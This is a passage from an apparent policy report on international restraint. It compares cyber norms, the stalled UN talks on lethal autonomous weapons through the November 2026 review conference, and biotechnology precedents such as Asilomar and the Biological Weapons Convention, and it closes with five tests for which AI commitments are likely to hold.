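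The sequence resembles that of the IMF members that lifted their payment restrictions before signing Article VIII, so the pledge's apparent effect was probably due in part to a change already under way. The agreement may still have contributed, since the sharpest fall came during the months of bargaining before it. FireEye could also count only the intrusions it found, and its data would have shown the same fall if hackers had become more selective or more skilful.

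There were signs of cheating from the start. CrowdStrike, another American security company, reported that hackers linked to China had tried to break into seven technology and pharmaceutical companies in the three weeks after the announcement, starting the day after it. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement, though he accepted that attacks had dropped after it. The next month American prosecutors charged two men with stealing data from more than 45 technology companies in association with China's Ministry of State Security. By then the two countries were in a trade war, and Beijing had less to gain from keeping a promise it had made to avoid sanctions.

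The record therefore shows only that a specific promise between two governments, backed by a credible threat, coincided with less theft for perhaps two years. No comparable measurement exists for any of the 11 UN norms.

### Attacks on infrastructure

On 23 December 2015, the day the General Assembly called on states to follow the new norms, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine for several hours. Ukraine blamed Russia within days. The United States did not bring charges until October 2020, when it accused six Russian military intelligence officers of this attack and several others. Russia, which had helped write the norms, denied responsibility.

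Western governments later became quicker to name attackers. Hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems across Europe in the first hours of Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, and the EU, Britain and the United States jointly blamed Moscow within 11 weeks. But Russia was already under heavy sanctions for the invasion itself, so the accusation added little pressure.

A state can prepare an attack without clearly breaking the norm, which concerns activity that damages or impairs infrastructure. Hidden access does neither until somebody uses it. In February 2024 American agencies and their allies reported that a Chinese group known as Volt Typhoon had broken into the networks of American energy, water, transport and communications operators, and in some cases had kept access for at least five years. They believed China wanted to be able to disrupt these services in a crisis.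 China denied involvement. The New York Times reported in 2019 that the United States had placed code in Russia's power grid, which Trump denied.

These cases became public because investigators discovered them, but nobody can count the attacks that governments considered and rejected. The norm may have prevented some. Still, the cases show that accepting the norm was not enough to stop a government that saw a military advantage in ignoring it.

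### What carries over to AI, and what does not

Cyber norms have survived repeated violations because a government that breaks them does not have to withdraw its support. It can deny the violation and remain listed as a supporter. AI declarations can last in the same way, so lasting a decade would be poor evidence that governments had followed them.

The cyber talks set a more encouraging precedent on participation. At least 60 countries competed for 20 seats on the expert group that failed in 2017, according to Tikk and Kerttunen, whereas any state could join the open-ended groups that began work in 2019 and 2021. The military AI summits face a similar complaint from governments that doubt whether a forum outside the UN can last. Opening the cyber talks helped them recover, but so did Russia's stake in the open group, which it had proposed. The drawback was that every member could block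 consensus, as the missing checklist shows. *From Cyberspace to AI*, a UNIDIR study (Lopez Conte, 2026), examines cyber diplomacy for similar lessons about cooperation and accountability in military AI.

Slow attribution is a worse problem for AI declarations than for cyber norms, even though hackers are hard to trace. A cyberattack has a victim, who usually learns of it eventually and has a strong reason to investigate. Many AI promises concern how a state tests or supervises its own systems, and breaking one leaves no foreign victim with a reason to investigate.

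Frontier AI is in one respect easier to monitor than cyber weapons. Training the most capable models takes large data centres that outsiders can see, while a small team can write a cyber weapon on ordinary computers.

The cyber norms also depend on what a government knew or intended. They cover activity that "intentionally damages" infrastructure and cases where a state "knowingly" lets others misuse its territory. AI agents that choose their own targets while pursuing a broad instruction could do the same damage without any official intending it, and a government could then truthfully deny a breach.

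## What have 13 years of talks on autonomous weapons shown?

Russia wanted a treaty in the cyber talks and the United States resisted one, but both resist binding rules on lethal autonomous weapons, which most other governments want. Diplomats in Geneva agreed in November 2013 to discuss these weapons, but experts did not adopt a description of them until September 2026, almost 13 years later. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the conference documents, summarises the description as covering a system that combines weapons with other technology, can identify, select and attack a target without an operator stepping in, and can kill. The description excludes cases in which the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the time. It therefore excludes a missile sent to hit a particular bridge at dawn,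 but covers a drone sent to patrol a valley for six hours and strike any tank it recognises.

### How one member can hold up the talks

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty about weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. Each protocol its members add covers one type of weapon and binds only the states that join it. The convention has 128 members, and 111 of them had joined the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons by May 2026.

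Members held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Any member can take part, unlike in the cyber groups, which have limited seats, but the same consensus rule applies. Members need consensus on the experts' report, at the annual meeting where they consider it, and at the review conference they hold about every five years. A government therefore has three chances to block a proposal, and can do so as easily by objecting to the agenda as to the proposal itself.

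In 2021 the experts failed to agree on a report for that year's review conference, and the chair published a summary instead (Digital Watch, *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work*, 2021). The members' annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. Delegates skipped the general debate and set the dates of the next meetings.

The most productive period began in 2023, when members told the experts to formulate "elements of an instrument" without prejudging its nature, a mandate described in UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*. "Instrument" can mean a treaty or a nonbinding text, so governments that disagreed about which they wanted could still work on the same draft.

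### Why everyone accepted the 11 guiding principles

The group's best-known text is a set of 11 guiding principles. The experts agreed on ten in 2018 and added one in 2019, and the members endorsed all 11 that November. In summary:

- International humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, applies fully to these weapons.
- Humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines.
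- Interaction between humans and machines should ensure that any use is lawful.
- Armed forces should operate the weapons within a responsible chain of human command.
- States must check whether a new weapon would be illegal.
- They should consider hacking, theft by terrorists and the spread of the technology.
- They should assess and reduce risks during design, testing and deployment.
- They should consider how the technology could help armed forces obey the law.
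- Policymakers should not treat the machines as if they were people.
- Nothing agreed should hamper peaceful uses of the technology.
- The CCW is an appropriate place to deal with the subject.

Several of these principles restate duties that states already had. None of them bans a weapon, and because the text did not define autonomous weapons, no government could tell which of its own weapons it covered. The drafters also wrote about "human-machine interaction" instead of "human control", which could have implied a minimum amount of control.

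The list also contained something for each camp. The United States had argued that autonomy could make attacks more accurate, and the eighth principle left room for that argument. Countries with civilian robotics industries got a promise about peaceful uses. The last principle suited governments that wanted a CCW protocol, but also Russia, because it has a veto in the CCW. Treaty supporters gained a statement on human responsibility that other governments have since reused, including in the 2024 REAIM text on military AI.

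### What the main camps want

Many treaty supporters would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, would ban weapons that target people and weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict. The strongest argument for new rules is that autonomous weapons make the existing ones hard to apply. A commander must judge whether a target is military and whether an attack would harm too many civilians, and the answers can change within minutes. Somebody who launches a patrolling drone six hours before it fires cannot make those judgements about the actual attack. If the drone then hits a school bus, the commander may have reasonably trusted the software and the programmer may have made no criminal error. In that case, nobody is held responsible for the deaths. The ICRC also objects morally to letting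 an algorithm decide who dies. One of its legal advisers, Georgia Hinds, says in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that this is "not something that you can fix with better technology".

The United States and several of its allies prefer a nonbinding text. In a paper dated 4 November 2026, Washington argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits and that autonomous functions, used properly, can reduce the danger to civilians. It also said that governments could revise a nonbinding text as technology changes and apply it at once, without ratification. The United States, Britain, Japan and three other countries had already proposed nonbinding principles to the group in 2022, when Joe Biden was president.

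Existing law does cover a good deal. It prohibits attacking civilians with any weapon, and using a weapon that cannot tell them from soldiers. But it does not specify how long a drone may search, or over how large an area, before the person who launched it can no longer be said to have judged the attack. Governments that agree the law applies can still disagree about those limits. The claim that existing law suffices is also a weak reason to oppose a new protocol. If the law already forbids the worst of these weapons, a protocol repeating the ban would not further restrict a law-abiding army. The American objection makes more sense as a worry that treaty drafters would go further than existing law and ban weapons that the Pentagon considers lawful.

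Japan is cautious for a different reason. A protocol without Russia, North Korea and China would restrain Japan but not these neighbours. Japan told the UN in 2024 that it did not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons, but that it wanted effective rules agreed with the countries that have the technology, rather than legally binding ones.

China's position lies between the two. In 2018 it told the experts that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It listed five features of such weapons: they are lethal, operate without human control throughout a task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. The best arguments for this approach are that nobody defends such weapons, and that outsiders can sometimes see how an army uses a weapon but seldom what its laboratories are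 developing. The objection is that hardly any weapon has all five features, and few generals want one they cannot switch off, so China could join such a ban and give up almost nothing.

### The review conference of November 2026

The experts adopted their elements by consensus on 4 September 2026, their Dutch chair told the conference's preparatory committee (United Nations, 2026). Besides the definition, the text calls for responsible human command, suitable limits on target types and on an operation's duration and area, and a way to deactivate the weapon where feasible. The ICRC objected that the text mostly confirmed general principles of existing law and no longer included a ban on unpredictable weapons, despite broad support for one.

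Treaty supporters wanted the review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, to start negotiations based on the elements. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a ban, had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the text, 66 of them CCW members. Proposals for the experts' next steps differed mostly in the legal status of the result and the time allowed.

| | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
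|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A nonbinding text | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Another proposal before the conference | A protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

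Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and a dispute over observers' rights disrupted the meeting, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The members never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. On the last day, the delegation from Egypt, which has signed the convention but not ratified it, shouted at the chair over the exclusion of non-members.

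The talks ended before dawn on Saturday 21 November. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", so the final text asks the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The instrument should explain which principles of humanitarian law apply to autonomous weapons and how to implement those principles. The experts must also recommend its legal form, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol. They will meet on 1–5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and the chair will brief the annual meeting that November.

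Supporters of the outcome can point to progress. The experts previously had to collect elements of an instrument, and now they are to write the instrument and recommend what kind it should be. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, welcomed this as a significant step forward. But the recommendation also requires consensus, so a single government can keep the word "binding" out of the 2028 report.

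Russia received most of the blame for the collapse of the talks. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting, reports that diplomats accused Russia of filibustering while American delegates looked for a compromise. This account may be too favourable to the United States, because once Russia had refused, no other government needed to. The conference therefore could not show how many others would have blocked a treaty if Russia had not.

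Accounts of the European positions conflict. The Guardian's report after the conference listed France, Germany and Britain among the countries that resisted a binding law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the same newspaper had earlier named France and Germany among 50 states calling for a negotiating mandate, a call that Britain did not join. The joint call is better evidence of the official French and German positions than a journalist's summary of the mood at the conference.

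### What happens where a majority is enough

The UN General Assembly can pass a resolution over the objections of any state. Its First Committee has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023, and its requests have become firmer.

| Year | What the Assembly asked for | For | Against | Abstained | States against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A report on governments' views | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
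| 2024 | Consultations in New York | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | Completion of the elements, "with a view to future negotiations" | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | A move by CCW members to negotiate an instrument | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

China abstained all four times. The other states that abstained in 2023 were Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

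The United States voted for the UN resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024 and against them in 2025 and 2026. The change of administration probably explains the switch better than the wording does, since the 2025 text, General Assembly resolution 80/57, called for little more than the experts in Geneva were already doing.

Support barely changed as the requests became firmer, which seems to contradict the prediction that specific texts attract fewer governments. However, the resolutions became more specific about the next diplomatic steps and included little about what armies must give up. A government can vote for negotiations without knowing whether it will like the treaty. The 163 governments that voted in favour may not all favour a binding treaty either, since an "instrument" need not be binding. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous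 weapons*, a count from during the conference, is a better guide to support for binding rules.

Even that number may be too high, because a government that expects Russia to object can call for a treaty without much risk of having to ratify one. China and Iran both expressed support for, or openness to, a new protocol at the conference, and so did Ukraine, which is fighting a war with drones. Some of these governments surely meant it, but in a forum where any state can veto a treaty, support for one is little evidence that a government would ratify it.

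### Why block a treaty that you need not join?

Russia could have let other countries write a protocol and then refused to join it. A treaty that restrained Ukraine, Poland and Germany but not Russia would have given Russia a military advantage. Fear of helping a rival therefore cannot explain Russia's objection, though it explains Japan's caution much better.

A more likely reason is that a treaty can make a weapon disreputable even for states that haven't joined. Its members might refuse to sell parts for such weapons, to let an ally base them on their territory, or to fight beside troops who use them. This matters most to the United States, which depends on allies and on private companies that have their own reputations to protect.

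In that case, a nonbinding text is also useful to states that do not want a binding one. While the CCW talks continue, cautious governments have a reason not to start a treaty elsewhere, and the principles and elements give them some results to point to while they wait. The American proposal fits this reading closely, because it would have settled in advance that the result was nonbinding and kept the experts working until 2031. But a government that sincerely thought the technology was changing too fast for a treaty would write the same proposal, and nothing in the record lets us tell the two motives apart.

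Russia's conduct fits less well. A government using soft law as a shield should want the soft process to run smoothly, but Russia held up the agenda and nearly caused the conference to end without a result. It seems to prefer no new text at all, and to accept a nonbinding one when the other states would otherwise leave.

### Step towards a treaty, or substitute for one?

Treaty supporters have gone outside the CCW before. In May 1996 its members tightened their protocol on landmines but did not ban the weapons. That October Canada invited like-minded governments to Ottawa and challenged them to sign a ban by the end of the following year. In December 1997, 122 states did so. The United States stayed out after failing to get the exceptions it had asked for. Russia, China and India also stayed out.

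Cluster munitions were banned by the same route. In November 2006 the CCW's review conference could not agree to negotiate a ban, and Norway announced a separate process. The next February, 46 states endorsed a short, nonbinding declaration in Oslo promising a treaty by the end of 2008. It led to the Convention on Cluster Munitions, a binding ban that negotiators adopted in May 2008. The declaration differed from the 2026 mandate in two important ways. Its endorsers had already decided that the result would be a treaty, and governments that opposed a ban had no veto over the talks.

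The consensus rule can also protect a treaty. After the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, the United States backed a weaker CCW protocol that would have allowed many newer ones. Some 50 states objected that it would undercut the ban, and the proposal failed in 2011.

States can also get around a blocked consensus by going to the General Assembly. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international arms sales. Its supporters took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority within a week. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same with the elements of September 2026, once diplomats had added the prohibitions left out in Geneva. The nonbinding drafting would then have been a step toward a treaty, because the slow work on a definition would already be done.

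So far, nonbinding agreement has worked more as a substitute for a binding treaty than as a step toward one. The 2019 principles and the 2026 elements both state that responsibility cannot pass to machines, and seven years of further talks have added a definition and a list of precautions but no ban. A treaty negotiated outside these talks would also have needed the definition, so campaigners are wrong to treat the time as simply wasted.

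Leaving the talks to write a separate treaty would be harder than it was for mines and cluster munitions. Many of the governments that banned those weapons had stocks of their own to destroy, and doctors could show voters the injuries. An autonomous weapon may look just like a remotely piloted one, and many of the leading developers are among the states least likely to join. Russia has laid vast numbers of mines across Ukraine, and five EU members have decided to leave the mine ban because of Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia or the United States would still bind its members, shape what their companies sell and give the stigma against these weapons time to grow. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munitions ban, told the Guardian that negotiators can finish such a treaty in 15 months. They probably could, but the countries most exposed to Russian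 drones would then have to decide whether to join it.

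## Why has restraint lasted in some areas of biotechnology without a treaty?

Some of the longest-lasting restraint in biotechnology exists without a worldwide treaty. No scientist has credibly claimed to have cloned a human baby, and only one has announced the birth of gene-edited children. By contrast, the Soviet Union joined a treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly built a huge arsenal of them. These cases suggest conditions that make restraint last, only some of which hold for AI.

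### The pause on recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genes from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into E. coli, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how a scientist who taught Mertz in a summer course feared that the bacteria could spread a cancer-causing gene and urged Berg to stop the experiment. Berg held off on the experiment.

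Other researchers soon gave E. coli new genes for antibiotic resistance. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that gave bacteria antibiotic resistance they did not already have, or that joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

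In February 1975 about 150 scientists from several countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how recombinant DNA research should proceed. According to *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), they agreed that most work could resume if the safeguards matched the estimated risk, with stricter protection at first. The safeguards included sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. Participants ruled out a few experiments, such as copying genes from the most dangerous pathogens.

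The conference had no power to enforce any of this, but the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) did, because it funded most of the research and could withhold its money. Its 1976 guidelines set four levels of physical containment and three levels of biological containment, which relied on bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. At the middle biological level, only one bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive there. Comparable bodies in other countries issued their own guidelines. American legislators proposed several laws but passed none.

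The NIH relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA research within a few years. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, attribute this to evidence that scientists had done millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health, and that good high schools were teaching the technique. *Scientific slop*, a 2026 paper on AI-written research, instead blames competition for the end of most restrictions within a decade. Both probably contributed. Laboratories racing to make insulin wanted looser rules, but competition cannot explain why the feared accidents never happened.

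Scientists did not always follow the strict early NIH guidelines. In early 1977, a researcher working on the rat insulin gene at the University of California, San Francisco, used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. Yi reports that the scientists discovered the breach on 4 February and kept working with the clones before eventually destroying them. Privately funded laboratories did not have to follow the guidelines.

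### Why governments agreed on one cloning text and split over another

UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, adopted its nonbinding Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights without dissent in November 1997, nine months after scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep. The declaration rules out practices "contrary to human dignity" and gives one example, reproductive cloning, which means creating a baby who is a genetic copy of someone else. No government wanted to defend reproductive cloning, and the text left states to work out which other practices it covered.

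In 2001 France and Germany proposed a UN treaty against reproductive cloning. Governments agreed on that aim, but the United States, Costa Rica and others also wanted to ban research cloning, in which scientists make a cloned embryo to obtain stem cells without starting a pregnancy. Supporters of the wider ban believed research cloning destroyed human life, while Britain had recently made it legal. In November 2003 Iran, on behalf of the Organization of the Islamic Conference, proposed postponing the debate for two years. The motion passed by 80 votes to 79, according to the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*.

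Governments then gave up on a treaty and settled for a declaration that calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning that are "incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". The UN General Assembly's *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning* (2005) records 84 votes in favour, 34 against and 37 abstentions, so fewer than half of the 191 members supported it. Britain, China, France, India, Japan and South Korea voted against. Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban* reports that the Bush administration claimed victory, while Britain and other countries that allowed research cloning expected the declaration not to affect their work.

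The 2005 wording was vague enough for Britain to argue that its research respected human dignity. Britain still did not vote for it, because supporters had spent three years explaining that they meant research cloning too. The dispute over research cloning also prevented a binding ban on reproductive cloning, which everyone had accepted. France took a similar risk at the Paris AI summit by adding disputed subjects to a text that might otherwise have kept the support the Bletchley declaration had.

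### Gene-edited babies

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo, so the resulting child can pass the change to later generations. The scientific academies of the United States, Britain and China helped organise the first international summit on it in Washington in December 2015. The summit's organising committee stated that using the technique to start a pregnancy would be irresponsible until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Like the Asilomar participants, the committee could not enforce this. *Governing with public engagement*, a 2024 review, traces two norms in this field back to Asilomar: testing in animals before people, and giving the public a chance to review new uses.

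In November 2018, on the eve of the second summit in Hong Kong, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had altered as embryos to try to protect them from HIV. A third child with edited genes was born in 2019. The summit's organisers condemned the experiment but called for a responsible route towards clinical trials. In 2019, several prominent scientists, including some inventors of the gene-editing technique he used, responded by proposing a moratorium of several years.

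Chinese investigators found that He Jiankui had raised the money himself, evaded supervision and forged an ethics approval. China had guidelines against pregnancies with gene-edited embryos but no criminal law specifically about them, so in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen jailed him for three years for practising medicine illegally. Since March 2021, Chinese criminal law has allowed up to seven years in prison for implanting a gene-edited or cloned human embryo in serious cases.

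In July 2021, the World Health Organization published a governance framework for human genome editing that recommended a registry of research, a way for people to report dangerous or unethical work, and standards that national regulators could adopt. The organization cannot punish scientists who ignore these recommendations, and most of the legal force lies in national policies. A 2020 survey by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that, of 96 countries with relevant policies, 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with possible exceptions, and none expressly allowed it. The third international summit on human genome editing, held in London in 2023, concluded that the practice "remains unacceptable at this time".

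More countries are turning to law while embryo editing improves. In July 2026 Japan's parliament passed a law to prevent the birth of gene-edited "designer babies" (Tuoi Tre News, *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'*, 2026). A month earlier, researchers had reported editing human embryos at the single-cell stage, which alarmed other scientists (Tangermann, *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*, 2026). Origin Genomics, a New York startup, hopes to prove that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks (Stein, *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, 2026). In October two American bioethicists, Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson, called for enforceable international rules before the technology reaches clinics (*Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances*,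 2026).

The restraint has survived one open violation, but prison sentences and national bans helped, and a declaration alone would have left He Jiankui free to continue.

### A binding ban without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which bans developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, took effect in 1975, a month after Asilomar. Prior (2026) notes in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* that the treaty has 189 parties and no independent inspection body. The United States had already renounced these weapons in 1969, according to a statement in Scoop's *Commemorating The 50th Anniversary Of The Biological Weapons Convention*, so joining required it to give up little.

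The Soviet Union also joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat until Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's role in 1992. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States that year, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed the Americans had given up their biological weapons. Soviet scientists also used genetic engineering to make bacteria resist antibiotics, one of the experiments the 1974 letter had asked everyone to postpone. The claim that everyone observed the pause can therefore apply only to laboratories whose work was open to view.

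BWC members negotiated an inspection protocol from 1995 until July 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. It argued that inspectors would miss cheating but could expose the secrets of American biodefence laboratories and drug companies. Coe and Vaynman identified this problem in arms control generally, and it is worse in biology because the same equipment has so many innocent uses. Lewis (2026) writes in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* that early proposals even considered restricting breweries.

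In September 2025 Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The Carnegie Endowment reports that Russia called the idea "brilliant". Little followed. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) describes an American presentation in Geneva that December, at which an under secretary of state suggested that AI could help governments complete their voluntary reports and flag worrying research. He mentioned verification measures at the end without connecting them to AI. On the same day Russia, whose praise had not committed it to anything, blocked the agenda of the members' annual meeting.

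Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention* predicts that AI will improve how members collect and compare information, but will not create inspections that they have not agreed to. Better software for analysing data does not settle the 2001 dispute, which was over what inspectors could see.

A working group set up in 2022 has tried to revive the subject. By the end of its August 2026 session, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of its draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). But every paragraph lapses if members cannot agree on the whole report. Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States questioned wording about legally binding verification. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026)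 lists export controls among the hardest disputes. The group has one session left, on 7–11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027.

The convention may still have helped prevent the wide spread of biological weapons that many commentators had feared, and the CBW Events reports credit it with a major part in this. Lewis says the use of such weapons has also been limited because they are unpredictable and may infect the attacker. These risks did not deter every government, as the Soviet programme shows.

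### What made restraint last

| | Recombinant DNA | Human reproductive cloning | Heritable editing | Biological weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military gain | Some, in secret programmes | None | None so far | Doubtful, but Moscow pursued it | Potentially large |
| Commercial gain | Large within a few years | Small | Small, but startups see a market | None | Very large |
| Moral aversion | Limited | Strong | Strong, weaker where it prevents disease | Strong | Strong only for some uses |
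| Who could do it | Few laboratories in 1974 | Few laboratories | Many, with a fertility clinic's help | Many states | A few companies |
| Main outside control | Research funders | National laws | National laws | Treaty without inspections | Few binding limits |
| Result | Universal pause, then looser rules | No credible report of a birth | Three known births | Massive cheating by one member | Mostly voluntary pledges |

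Restraint has lasted best where breaking it offered little gain and most people found the act repugnant. Cloning and embryo editing both met these conditions, so comparing them does not reveal which matters more. Companies such as Origin Genomics may provide a test. If embryo editing becomes safe and profitable and the bans still hold, aversion and law can sustain restraint without low rewards. If governments instead start to lift the bans, the lack of profit probably mattered more.

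Restraint can last even when many laboratories could break it. Having few laboratories helped Berg reach nearly everyone with one letter, but restraint on embryo editing has survived the spread of cheap gene-editing tools to laboratories around the world. Funders could restrain scientists who needed NIH grants, but had little control over others. Journals can refuse a paper only after the experiment is done, so although none published He's paper on the twins, they could not prevent the births.

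Frontier AI best meets the condition of having few leading developers. The rewards are far larger than in any of the biological cases, and developers pay for their own research and can release a model without a journal's approval. The companies that supply chips and computing power are closest to the NIH's position, but they earn money from more training, whereas the NIH lost nothing by refusing a grant. Moral aversion applies to particular uses, such as letting a machine launch nuclear weapons, but not to building a more capable model, which many people would welcome.

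### Is Asilomar a model for AI?

The participants at Asilomar acted before anyone had come to harm, set strict rules on little evidence and treated their risk ratings as provisional. Berg and Singer think other regulators should do the same, since governments often wait for a disaster before acting and then keep the rules long after the danger has passed. An AI agreement could likewise start strict and loosen, or tighten, as tests improve. But biologists could feed weakened bacteria to animals and see whether any of the bacteria survived, while AI researchers have no equally simple way to check whether a model is safe.

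Critics object to what the conference left out. Yi notes that David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened it by excluding the genetic engineering of humans and military uses from discussion. The organisers also considered but did not invite Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to discuss who should control the technology. These limits helped 150 people reach agreement in under four days. An AI conference that excluded military use would avoid the subject on which governments most distrust one another.

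The scientists' motives were mixed as well. *Trust in Science*, a comparison with the debate on embryo editing, quotes Berg's later admission that researchers feared a public debate would bring "crippling restrictions". Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer signed the 1974 letter, and that November Stanford applied for a patent on their gene-cloning methods. Some signers came to regret it, including James Watson, who called the pause "a silly emotional response", according to Distillations, a science history magazine.

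AI researchers have already tried to repeat the 1974 pause. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no leading developer stopped. Berg and his colleagues had asked others to postpone experiments that they wanted to do themselves, whereas most people who signed the 2023 letter were not training such systems. Elon Musk, who signed it, had registered a new AI company that same month. Commercial ambition did not end the 1974 pause, but nobody was yet selling a product made with recombinant DNA.

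## Where can cooperation on AI be sustained?

Scientists have mostly held back from making gene-edited babies, with one known exception, while the Soviet Union produced biological weapons on an industrial scale after promising not to. Whether governments keep a promise about AI will likewise depend on what they give up by keeping it, what others can see, and who can enforce it.

### Five tests

The theories, together with the records on cyber operations, autonomous weapons and biotechnology, suggest five questions to ask about any proposed commitment:

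- Can other states see a breach quickly? The longer cheating stays hidden, the more a state gains before anyone responds. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet germ-weapons programme largely from defectors.
- Does keeping the promise forfeit an advantage? Giving up human cloning cost governments nothing, but an army whose drones wait for human approval may lose to one whose drones do not.
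- How many states must join? A few states can watch and punish one another more easily than a hundred can.
- Does each state gain even if others cheat? The hotline between Washington and Moscow was worth having even if the other side was dishonest about everything else.
- Can domestic bodies enforce it? A Chinese court could jail He Jiankui, whereas the scientists who had called his experiment irresponsible could only condemn it.

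The tests are not equally important. A state that gains even when others cheat has little need to monitor them, so visibility matters much less for it. Needing only a few members helps less if those members are rivals. The tests were drawn from the cases they are meant to explain, so their fit with those cases is not evidence for them. The forecasts for 2027 below are a fairer check on them.

| Subject | Breach visible quickly? | Restraint forfeits an advantage? | States needed | Gain if others cheat? | Domestic enforcement? | Prospect |
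|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessments and evaluation methods | Mostly | Very little | A handful | Yes | Yes, through testing institutes | Good |
| Help with computing power and skills | Yes, if the promise has a number | Little, except for advanced chips | Two | Yes | Yes, through budgets | Good |
| Channels for reporting incidents | Partly | Some | Two | Partly | Where law requires companies to report | Fair |
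| Human decision over nuclear use | No | Little for most | Nine | Yes | Yes, through military command | Fair to good |
| Limits on autonomous weapons | Rarely before use | Yes | The main producers and users | No | In some countries | Poor |
| Limits on frontier capabilities | Data centres yes, algorithms no | Yes, possibly a decisive one | Two at first | Only if leaders fear accidents | Possible, mostly untried | Poor for now |

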